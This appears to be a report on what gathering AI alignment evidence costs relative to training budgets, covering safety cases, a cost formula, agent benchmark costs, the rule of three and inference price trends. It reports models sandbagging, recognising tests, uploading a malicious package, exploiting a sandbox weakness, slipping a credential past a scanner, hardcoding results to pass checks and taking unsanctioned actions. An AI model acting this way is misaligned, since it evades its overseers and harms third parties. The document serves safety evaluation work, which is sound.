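# The cost of gathering evidence about AI alignment, compared with AI training budgets

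## What alignment evidence is and what its cost is compared with

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems behave as their developers intend and remain responsive to human oversight. Today these systems are mostly large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and then through reinforcement learning (RL), a form of trial and error in which the model earns rewards for completing tasks. A developer cannot infer a model's future behaviour from its training alone, so it has to test the model, study its internal workings and ask outside experts to check the conclusions. That work takes computing power, staff time and scarce expertise, which the developer could otherwise use to make the next model more capable.

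In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would delay its largest planned RL run while staff did smaller-scale training and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". A month later, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, lists stronger evidence of aligned behaviour among the requirements that slow OpenAI's releases.

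### Ability and disposition

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides tests for serious danger into two kinds. Capability evidence shows what a model can do when it tries, such as break into a server or deceive a person. Alignment evidence shows what the model tends to do when it could do otherwise, for example whether it breaks into the server when the job does not require it and nobody has allowed it.

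An incident at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows the difference between ability and disposition. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, while repeatedly saying it believed it was in a simulation. The upload had established the model's ability. To learn about its disposition, Anthropic edited the record of the episode so that the setting looked more clearly real, then ran the model again from there. The model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

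A model's ability scores do not predict its disposition. *VirtualCrime* (2026), a study that set models to work on simulated crimes, found two models that had similar task records but different rates of "over-harm", its measure of harmful propensity, at 18.3% and 5.0%. Interviewing the models afterwards, the cheapest conceivable alignment test, did not separate them. Under firmer questioning, models with high and low propensities both mostly refused to answer.

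### Why "it could not do harm" stops working

Developers increasingly present their evidence as a safety case, a practice borrowed from other safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The evidence a developer has to pay for depends on which argument the case rests on.

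The simplest argument, inability, is that the model could not cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps. A red team, meaning a group that plays the adversary, lists the ways in which the model or its users could cause a catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks that a model must be able to do to carry out the real plan. Engineers train the model specifically to do those tasks, and if it still fails, the developer concludes that it could not cause the catastrophe. The hardest step to defend is showing that the red team is about as inventive as the people and models it stands in for.

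An argument that a model is unable to do harm requires relatively little testing, since it also covers motives that nobody has examined. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a model too weak at hacking to do harm even when a skilled human uses it. Such a model probably cannot do harm by hacking on its own either, whatever its goals are, so the developer need not design a test for every way in which those goals might go wrong. However, a misaligned model might sandbag, or deliberately fail the test, so even a capability test needs some check on the model's disposition.

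Once a model passes the proxy tasks, developers can no longer argue that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI was close to that point in August 2026, when it had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in its risk framework. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to turn next to control, the claim that a model cannot cause a catastrophe given the sandboxes, monitors and other restrictions around it. Testers check this claim by assuming the model tries as hard as it can to get around the restrictions. The evidence therefore still concerns ability, and a sufficiently able model undermines it too. OpenAI says it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment as the model gains broader access.

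The stage after control is trustworthiness, where the developer argues that the model could cause serious harm but reliably does not. (Clymer and colleagues add a last stage, deference, in which people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have already earned trust.) A trustworthiness argument rests directly on alignment evidence, and it is expensive for two reasons. First, it requires broad testing. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down may not show what it would do given a real opportunity to prevent it. Testers therefore need many settings, including some that convincingly present such an opportunity. Second, the methods are immature. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes inability arguments as relatively well established and the alternatives as lacking established methods and untried in practice, so a developer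 who needs alignment evidence often has to pay to develop the test as well as run it.

The change from one argument to the next is gradual. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it committed to such reports to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". The report's central claim is that the company's alignment assessment found no sign that the model consistently pursues dangerous goals. Yet the report supports this with a claim about capability, that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. If later models become better at deception, or at recognising that they are being tested (evaluation awareness), the same assessment will justify less confidence at the same cost.

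### Four sources of evidence

Most alignment evidence comes from four activities.

- Agentic evaluations put a model to work on a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and testers examine what it did along the way.
- Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt by people or other models to make a model or its safeguards fail.
- Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, looking for instance for signs that it knows something its answers conceal.
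- In expert review, specialists who did not produce the evidence examine it and judge whether it supports the developer's conclusion.

Ordinary use of a model also supplies some evidence and adds little to the cost of testing, but this evidence arrives only after people have been exposed to the model. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also judged several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments, and wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

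### A model of the cost

A simple formula covers most of these activities:

**total cost = F + N × (T × p + h × w)**

F is the fixed cost of building the test. N is the number of runs, where a run is one complete attempt by a model at one task. Each run uses T tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text, at a price of p per token. A person spends h hours reviewing each run, at an hourly wage of w.

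In an invented example, a test costs $200,000 to build and needs 1,000 runs. Each run uses 2 million tokens at $10 per million and half an hour of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour. A run therefore costs $20 in computing and $50 in labour, and the whole test costs $270,000. If the tasks become ten times longer, and token use and reading time grow in proportion, the total rises to $900,000. If the price of tokens then falls by 90%, the total drops only to $720,000, because reviewers' time accounts for $500,000 of it. If an automated grader then screens the runs and cuts the reviewer's average time back to half an hour per run, the total returns to $270,000, excluding the cost of the grader.

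T and h are likely to rise with the length of the tasks that models take on. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that an internal model built for long-running work misbehaved in ways that its existing tests had not captured. In one case, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post a result to a public website, where earlier models had given up. A test that stopped after ten minutes would have recorded nothing wrong. In another case, the model got an access credential past a security scanner by splitting it in two and rejoining the pieces later. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a reviewer has to follow the whole transcript, which records what the model read, wrote and did. OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should run for as long as the model does in real use.

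N rises as the failures testers are looking for become rarer. If a model misbehaves in one run in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. If it misbehaves in one run in 100,000, they need about 300,000. At the invented example's $70 per run, the first search costs $210,000 and the second $21 million. Clymer and colleagues call rare inputs that trigger catastrophic behaviour "black swans", and warn that they can be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to occur in use. More runs help only if the test resembles actual use, and they don't help if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test.

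F can grow too, because a capable model needs an environment that is both convincing and secure. OpenAI wrote that making its model training and testing environments more secure had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Other factors lower the cost of gathering evidence. The price per token can fall for models of the same ability, AI systems can write tests and grade runs, and a developer can reuse a test on the next model. Shevlane and colleagues also recommend testing in the settings most likely to reveal a failure, and one such test can replace many random ones. An example is a honeypot, a situation that offers a model a tempting chance to misbehave.

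The formula fits agentic evaluations and automated red-teaming best. F may make up most of the cost of interpretability, because researchers must build tools before they can examine anything. The cost of expert review is nearly all h × w. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an agreement for Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to place six people within OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of skilled labour for one assessor. The formula also leaves out the cost of delay, which does not appear in testing budgets. Delaying a training run by two months to wait for evidence may cost the developer far more than the tests.

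### What to divide the bill by

This report compares assurance spending with AI training budgets. Assurance spending is the money, compute and staff time used to find out whether a model is safe, as distinct from making it safer or more capable. The total depends on where this line is drawn. For example, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). This kind of monitoring is mainly a safeguard, since its job is to catch and stop bad behaviour, although its logs can later serve as evidence. Counting the whole 20% as assurance spending would make that spending look much larger.

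The cost of alignment evidence is commonly compared with one of three amounts. The first is the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. The second is R&D compute spending, which covers all the computing a developer uses for research and training, including experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released, but not the computing used to serve customers. The third is the company's total spending, which also includes serving customers, salaries, buildings and marketing. These amounts differ widely. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

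Take an invented company that releases one model in a year and spends $5 million on assurance.

| Compared with | Amount | Assurance spending as a share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final training run | $50 million | 10% |
| R and D compute | $500 million | 1% |
| Whole company spending | $2 billion | 0.25% |

The same assurance spending can be a tenth of one budget and a quarter of one per cent of another, so a company's spokesman and its critic could give very different figures and both be truthful. The cost of the final training run is a suitable comparison for questions about a single model, such as whether a developer looked hard at what it was about to release. R and D compute is better for asking how a company divides its research effort, but assurance spending includes wages and R and D compute does not, so it is cleaner to compare testing compute with all research compute. The company's total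 spending shows what it could afford.

The choice matters just as much with real figures. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, calls evaluation a "rounding error" for frontier models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train. It also describes The Well, a collection of physics simulations for testing small scientific models. Training one such model can take 12 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, but testing a new design across the whole collection takes 80 such trainings, so evaluation costs far more than training any one model.

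### Three questions about growth

Arguments over whether alignment evidence is becoming too expensive often treat three questions as one, though their answers can differ. Does a given piece of evidence cost more than it did last year? Does the evidence needed to reach the same confidence cost more? Does assurance spending grow as fast as training spending?

Another invented example shows how the cost per run, the cost of reaching a given level of confidence, and actual spending can change differently. Last year a run cost $100, and a developer needed 10,000 runs to be reasonably sure of its model. It paid for all of them, spending $1 million on assurance and $100 million on training. This year a run costs $50, but the new model works on longer tasks in more settings, so the same confidence takes 60,000 runs, or $3 million. The developer spends $2 million on assurance and $400 million on training.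 The cost per run has halved, but the cost of the same confidence has tripled. Assurance spending has doubled in dollars but halved as a share of training spending, and it is $1 million less than the developer needs.

Spending a steady share of the training budget on evidence does not show that there is enough of it either. If the new model had needed 200,000 runs, they would have cost $10 million, and the same 1% of the training budget would have covered only $4 million. The amount of evidence needed can also jump when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic (2025) wrote a trial risk report on Claude Opus 4, which had not reached the company's threshold for AI research ability, to practise producing the kind of evidence it expected to need for models that did.

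Of the three, the cost of a given test is the easiest to measure, but most published cost data concern capability tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* collects prices that are overwhelmingly for benchmarks of coding, web navigation, scientific work and similar skills. The computing cost of each run should be similar for alignment tests, because a run of a given length on a given model uses about as much computing whether it tests skill or conduct. Labour can cost more, because a program can often check whether code works, but a person may have to read the transcript to decide whether the model deceived its user while writing it. Alignment tests can also need more runs, since a single success can show that a model is able to do something, but a single run without misbehaviour can't show that it will never misbehave. The price of a capability test is therefore closer to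 a minimum than to an estimate of the price of an alignment test of similar length.

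## What long agent tests cost: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the UK AI Security Institute

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a ranking of AI agents hosted at Princeton University, provides one of the most detailed public accounts of what agentic evaluation costs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 each. The models read and wrote about 2.5 billion tokens, an average of 115,000 per run. All nine benchmarks measure capability, so these costs apply to alignment tests only where the runs are of similar length.

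The $40,000 covers computing but not the labour of building the tests, which is F in the formula above. Before HAL, setting up one benchmark could take someone a week, and running its tasks one after another could take several more weeks. Kapoor and colleagues wrote a shared harness, software that gives agents tasks and records what they do, and spread the runs over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the running time to hours. Maintaining the harness took more labour because companies changed the interfaces to their models without warning. One provider replaced a model but kept its name, so results from before and after the switch were not comparable.

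### Cheap and expensive configurations

Costs varied widely around the average of $1.84. On all 300 web-browsing tasks in Online Mind2Web, an agent built on GPT-5 cost $171 to run and one built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, yet their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of that benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

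Ndzomga (2026) later collected the leaderboard's costs for 242 passes in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*. A pass is one agent's attempt at every task in a benchmark. The total was about $46,000, close to the original bill after accounting for runs added since then. The table gives the fees for seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Median cost of a pass | Highest cost of a pass | Cost per task |
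|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GAIA | Web research | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.05 to $17.14 |
| Online Mind2Web | Web browsing | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.02 to $5.37 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Software repair | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $0.08 to $32.00 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | $67 | $625 | $0.00 to $9.62 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing research papers | 45 | $66 | $510 | $0.05 to $11.33 |
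| USACO | Competitive programming | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.00 to $0.90 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.01 to $3.61 |

Part of the spread in cost comes from token prices. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. The rest comes largely from the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory, because it affects how many tokens the agent uses. Letting a model reason for longer adds to the cost, but in 21 of 36 comparisons its accuracy stayed the same or fell.

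Someone gathering alignment evidence usually can't choose a cheaper agent, as a customer could, because the test has to use the model the developer wants to release, in a scaffold like the one its users will have. If that model is new and expensive, the relevant price is nearer the top of each range than the median.

### What a single run leaves out

Most of HAL's results come from one run per task. Kapoor and colleagues write that some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, which made it too expensive to repeat runs to estimate the uncertainty in the scores. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calculates that running everything eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Random error in an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so eight runs per task would reduce it only by a factor of about 2.8. Repeating runs also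 would not correct a poor choice of tasks.

Repeated runs do show whether an agent is dependable. The same article cites a customer-service benchmark on which success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. If every task had carried the same 60% chance of success, the agent would have passed all eight runs on fewer than 2% of tasks. The 25% figure suggests that the agent handled some tasks reliably and repeatedly failed at others.

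Accuracy scores also give little information about how agents behave. An agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's credit card details. Kapoor and colleagues therefore used Docent, a tool in which language models search transcripts for specified behaviour, to check 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks against one set of criteria. Some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online, and others had written plausible results into their programs to pass the checks. On flight-booking tasks, agents sometimes paid with the wrong card.

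Using the wrong card may be a simple mistake, which would reflect the agent's ability rather than its alignment. Looking up the answers is closer to alignment evidence, because the agent could have attempted the task honestly. A capability test can therefore yield some alignment evidence for the added cost of reading its transcripts. That evidence is patchy, though, because nobody designed the tasks to give agents a choice between good and bad conduct.

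### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Researchers have found ways to greatly reduce the cost of older benchmarks made of separate questions. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied HELM, a collection of about 65,000 questions in 16 subject groups. Testing one model on all of it could cost more than $10,000 or take more than 4,000 hours on a graphics processor. They used the published results of 37 models to recalculate the ranking from random samples of the questions. A tenth of the questions gave nearly the same ranking, and a four-hundredth still sorted the models into the same small groups. They then designed a procedure that concentrates computing on ranking the best models accurately. This cut the computing needed by a factor of up to 200, with minor changes to the ranking.

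Such large cuts are possible because a score is an average, and the error in an average shrinks slowly as questions are added. For a model that answers 60% of questions correctly, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 questions, 1.5 points with 1,000 and 5 points with 100. A test of 100 questions is therefore usually enough to distinguish two models whose scores differ by 20 points.

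Even there, the saving comes only from asking fewer questions within each scenario. Perlitz and colleagues advise against dropping whole scenarios, because a different choice of scenarios could well have produced a different ranking. Models ranked next to each other also changed places often, even when all the questions were used. The figure of 100 to 200 times therefore applies only to a broad ordering of models on a fixed range of subjects.

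Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks to begin with. A 60% score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, and cutting the benchmark to 21 tasks raises that to nearly 11. Each task is also a long run, and its result can depend on the scaffold as much as on the model.

Ndzomga found that agent tests can still be shortened somewhat. His method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents have solved, because a task that almost every agent passes or fails does little to distinguish them. In the statistical model he uses, a task with pass rate p carries information proportional to p × (1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half. Across seven benchmarks, the filter removed 44% to 70% of tasks, making the tests 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives a slightly higher range of 2 to 3.5 times for the same work. An eighth benchmark,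 SciCode, had only about four tasks of medium difficulty, too few for the method to work.

The shorter tests preserved rankings much better than scores. When he tried the best selection methods on agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, about 90% of pairs of agents were still ranked in the right order, but predictions of their scores became much less accurate. He warns against using the method for claims about absolute ability. The method also needs full results from at least five to ten agents first, and a sudden jump in ability can make the selected tasks obsolete.

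This is a serious restriction for alignment evidence, because a safety claim usually depends on how often a model misbehaves, and ranking it against competitors doesn't measure that. The filter would also drop a task on which a model behaves well in 999 out of 1,000 runs, because p × (1 − p) is then about 0.001, compared with 0.25 when p is 0.5. Yet the one bad run could be what the tester most needs to find.

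A newer approach keeps all the tasks but shortens each run. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, trained two small statistical models on more than 21,000 past runs, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. Both models make predictions from a new agent's actions as it works, and the system stops the run once either prediction is confident enough. In one example, an agent made the correct repair at step 23 and spent the next 22 steps testing it. Stopping at step 23 would have given the same score for about half the cost.

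Across three benchmarks, the system saved 13% to 26% of steps, and its predictions were right for 89% to 97% of the runs it stopped. Agents' measured success rates changed by one or two percentage points on average. Testers can save more if they accept weaker evidence. On one benchmark, a lower threshold saved 63% of steps but changed success rates by about four percentage points. Shi and colleagues suggest combining early stopping with fewer tasks. If the savings multiplied, removing 58% of the tasks and 26% of the remaining steps would cut the cost of a test by a factor of about 3.2, far less than a factor of 100.

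Early stopping is poorly suited to tests of conduct. The system predicts whether an agent will complete its task, but an agent can still do something unauthorised after completing it. A predictor of misconduct would need many labelled examples, which are scarce when misconduct is rare. An error of one or two percentage points is also tolerable in a success rate but too large for a tester looking for failures that occur once in 1,000 runs.

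### Larger token budgets

These methods are meant to shorten tests, but research at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives reasons to lengthen them. Testers normally set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write before the run stops. A model that fails may lack the ability or may have run out of tokens.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested how much the token limit matters by evaluating up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. The main experiment covered six models from Anthropic and OpenAI and five of the benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times without being told whether its answers were right, and five more times with feedback on correctness after each answer. It could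 submit repeatedly in both conditions.

That design required nearly 24,000 runs, slightly more than HAL. The budgets allowed up to about 330 billion tokens, compared with the 2.5 billion HAL used. But many runs ended early because the model had found the right answer or was repeating itself.

The table compares the usual budgets in published tests with the larger budgets in the study. Where a benchmark's usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

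| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
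| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The extra budget made a large difference on two benchmarks and very little on the other three. AISI's summary of its work on budgets, *More compute, more capability*, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This is compatible with the small gains in the table, because published tests of those tasks often already allow several million tokens. How much a fixed budget lowers scores therefore depends on how tight the budget was.

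The Institute's two cybersecurity tests gave stronger evidence that token limits make models look less capable than they are. On the first, a set of 71 short challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The second is a single simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the Institute reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

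Newer models generally gain more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks that allowed this analysis, often because they could solve harder ones. On five of the six, later models also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later models mostly kept improving as the budget grew. A test with a fixed budget can therefore underestimate newer models more than older ones.

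In its cyber tests, AISI estimates a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For current frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster. A safety team that kept using the smaller budget for each new model would underestimate both the newest model's capabilities and the speed of progress.

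The evidence outside cybersecurity is thinner. The main experiment compares three generations from each of two companies, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 tasks. The reported margins on the two large gains in the table, about 11 and 10 points, are almost as big as the gains themselves. The study also counted a task as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct, and scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. However, every model used the same simple scaffold, and a better one might have made better use of the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues consider their results a conservative estimate of what larger budgets can achieve.

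All of this concerns capability, but budgets also matter for tests of behavior, as OpenAI's case of the hour-long search for a sandbox weakness showed. A more capable model can work longer before it reaches the point where it might misbehave, so testing its behavior requires a larger budget.

Token budgets also have to grow with task length. AISI compared how long 289 software and cyber tasks take humans with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human working time, or somewhat more slowly. According to the summary, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Those round numbers rise faster than the measured trend. Under that trend, a 40-hour task would need at most about 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, for example 200 million instead of 5 million.

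Agent benchmarks are already moving toward longer tasks. The median task in *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first version. Agents now average 318 tool calls per task, up from about 30.

### The price of showing that a failure is rare

Longer runs cost more each, and alignment evidence may need a great many of them. If a model fails in a fraction p of its runs, the chance that none of N independent runs fails is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. After N runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. The earlier figure of 3,000 runs for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 comes from this rule.

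The table shows what several bounds would cost at $1.84 a run, the HAL average, and at $282 a run, the cost in TasteVal, another agent test.

| Bound on the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Cost at $1.84 a run | Cost at $282 a run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $550 | $84,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,500 | $846,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $55,000 | $8.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $5.5 million | $846 million |

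A developer can easily afford the 1 in 1,000 bound for short tasks. For long tasks, the same bound costs as much as a substantial research project. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives $100 million as the upper end of the cost of training a frontier model. At $282 a run, a bound of 1 in a million would cost more than eight times that.

The bound needs to be stricter when people use the model more or when the failure is worse. If customers start a million runs a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 failures a day. That might be acceptable for rude emails, but not for break-ins at other companies.

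On a fixed budget, making runs longer also means doing fewer of them. Three billion tokens is enough for 3,000 runs of 1 million tokens or 60 runs of 50 million. If no run fails, the 3,000 short runs put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, but they don't test what happens after the first million tokens. The 60 long runs do test that, but they only lower the bound to 1 in 20.

These prices are low estimates, because the rule of three assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose a tester builds 100 scenarios and runs each 30 times. If the model always fails in certain scenarios and never in the rest, the repeats add nothing, and the test has only 100 independent observations. A test with no failures then puts an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, instead of 0.1%. Real models fall between this case and full independence, but the customer-service result above suggests that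 failures cluster by task. A tester can avoid the problem by writing thousands of different scenarios, but this adds to the fixed cost.

The calculation also assumes that the scenarios resemble real use and that the tester notices every failure. If reviewers catch only half of the failures, the same bound takes twice as many runs. Kapoor and colleagues checked by hand a sample of the transcripts that Docent had flagged, which shows how often it raised false alarms. Finding out how many failures it missed would require reading transcripts it had not flagged. Reviewing 3,000 runs at $50 each, the figure from the earlier invented example, would cost $150,000, far more than the $5,500 of computing.

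A single failure in 3,000 runs also weakens the bound, so the tester can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 630. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 again, the tester would need about 4,700 runs in total with no second failure.

Common failures are much cheaper to find than rare ones. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a test of agents' conduct, which is direct evidence about alignment. The agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate in those settings could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, but the problem clearly exists. At a rate of 8%, about 35 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such action. Those runs would cost around $65 at HAL's average price, or $9,900 at $282 a run.

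Showing that a developer has fixed the problem takes more testing. If the developer retrained the model and all 122 runs then showed no failures, that would put an upper bound of about 2.5% on the failure rate. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 25 times as many runs.

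## Whether cheaper inference offsets longer tests

A longer test does not have to cost more, because the price per token may fall as the number of tokens rises. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect of these changes. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best available model on the same benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. All the benchmarks measure capability, but a test of conduct needs about as much computing as a capability test of the same length.

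### How both trends can hold

Gundlach and colleagues collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares models. They multiplied each model's lowest price by the number of tokens it had used on three benchmarks, as recorded by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Counting tokens matters because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it reasons at length.

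They then fitted an equation to the results for each benchmark:

**log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × date**

The coefficient c measures how fast the price changes at a fixed score. The score enters as ln(Y / (1 − Y)), where Y is the fraction correct. The main estimates exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a customer would have little reason to choose it.

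| Benchmark | Kind of work | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

Software repair is the closest of the three to an agentic evaluation, and the interval for its price decline includes zero. The evidence for falling prices is therefore weakest for agentic evaluations, which cost the most.

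Gundlach and colleagues measured the rising trend by tracking the model that held the record score at each date. Only five to seven models per benchmark held the record, which helps explain why the estimate ranges from 3 to 18.

The trends are compatible because a higher score can take far more computing than a lower one. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much of it, the top-scoring model costs 10 times as much to run. On GPQA-Diamond, models improved about half as fast when the equation held the cost of the benchmark constant, so roughly half of the progress was associated with higher spending. The association was much weaker on the other two benchmarks.

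### What becomes cheaper

Most of the fall in inference prices comes from new models replacing old ones. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with estimates of model ability based on benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year, while the price of the same model fell by only about 7% a year. New models launched at prices similar to the models they surpassed, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly.

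Zhu's estimate of a 40% fall in prices each year is a factor of 1.7, far below the 5 to 10 estimated by Gundlach and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest ways to reach a given score, while Zhu estimates prices across the whole market. The 95% interval for his estimate runs from about 10% to 59% a year. Two months accounted for half of the decline, and he found no fall between January and July 2026. Because his data on token use came from a single measurement in mid-2026, he could neither establish that the price per completed task had fallen nor rule out a large fall.

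The 7% figure is often the relevant one for alignment evidence, because testers can't replace the model they are studying with a cheaper one of equal ability. Repeating last year's test on the same model costs nearly as much as it did then.

The newest models can also carry a large markup. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 at $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written, roughly 30 times the price of GPT-4o. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) attributes the premium on reasoning models to market power, citing DeepSeek-R1's launch at $0.55 per million tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. A developer testing its own model doesn't pay the markup, but an outside evaluator paying list prices does, so published prices may overstate what a developer spends on its own tests.

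### Testing an ability while it is expensive

In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier argues that falling prices are a reason to pay for expensive tests now. A test with a generous budget can reveal abilities that few people can afford yet but that will soon be cheap and widespread. An evaluator who waits for the price to fall learns about these abilities at about the same time as everyone else, including people who would misuse them. Cottier estimates that thorough, timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year.

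The early test gives more warning if inference prices fall slowly. Suppose an attempt at a dangerous task costs $10,000 today. If prices fall tenfold each year, it will cost $1,000 in one year. Reaching that price would take about 17 months if prices fall fivefold each year, and about four and a half years at Zhu's rate of 40% a year. Cottier cites falls of 9 to 900 times a year, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cautions that Epoch's earlier price data do not account for reasoning models and are probably unusually vulnerable to contamination, where test questions leak into training data. The case for early testing still holds at the slower rates, which would leave more time to act on the results.

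Cottier's argument is about capability, and only part of it applies to alignment. If an expensive model can break out of a sandbox, cheaper models will probably be able to do so later. But an expensive model declining to break out is weak evidence of how cheaper models will behave, since they may have been trained differently. Early tests can show developers what kinds of misconduct to look for, but developers still have to test each later model's behavior.

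### The dispute over agents' hourly costs

It is less settled whether frontier agents are becoming more expensive for the work they do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed measuring an agent's "hourly" cost, which is the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon divided by the hours the task takes a skilled person. If running an agent on a two-hour task costs $240, its hourly cost is $120, however quickly it finishes.

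Ord had asked METR for its cost data, but METR's total spending on a model was a poor guide. METR wants to measure a model's best performance, so it raises the budget until performance levels off, and sometimes well past that point. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, each attempt had a budget of 32 million tokens, although the gains beyond 5 million were modest.

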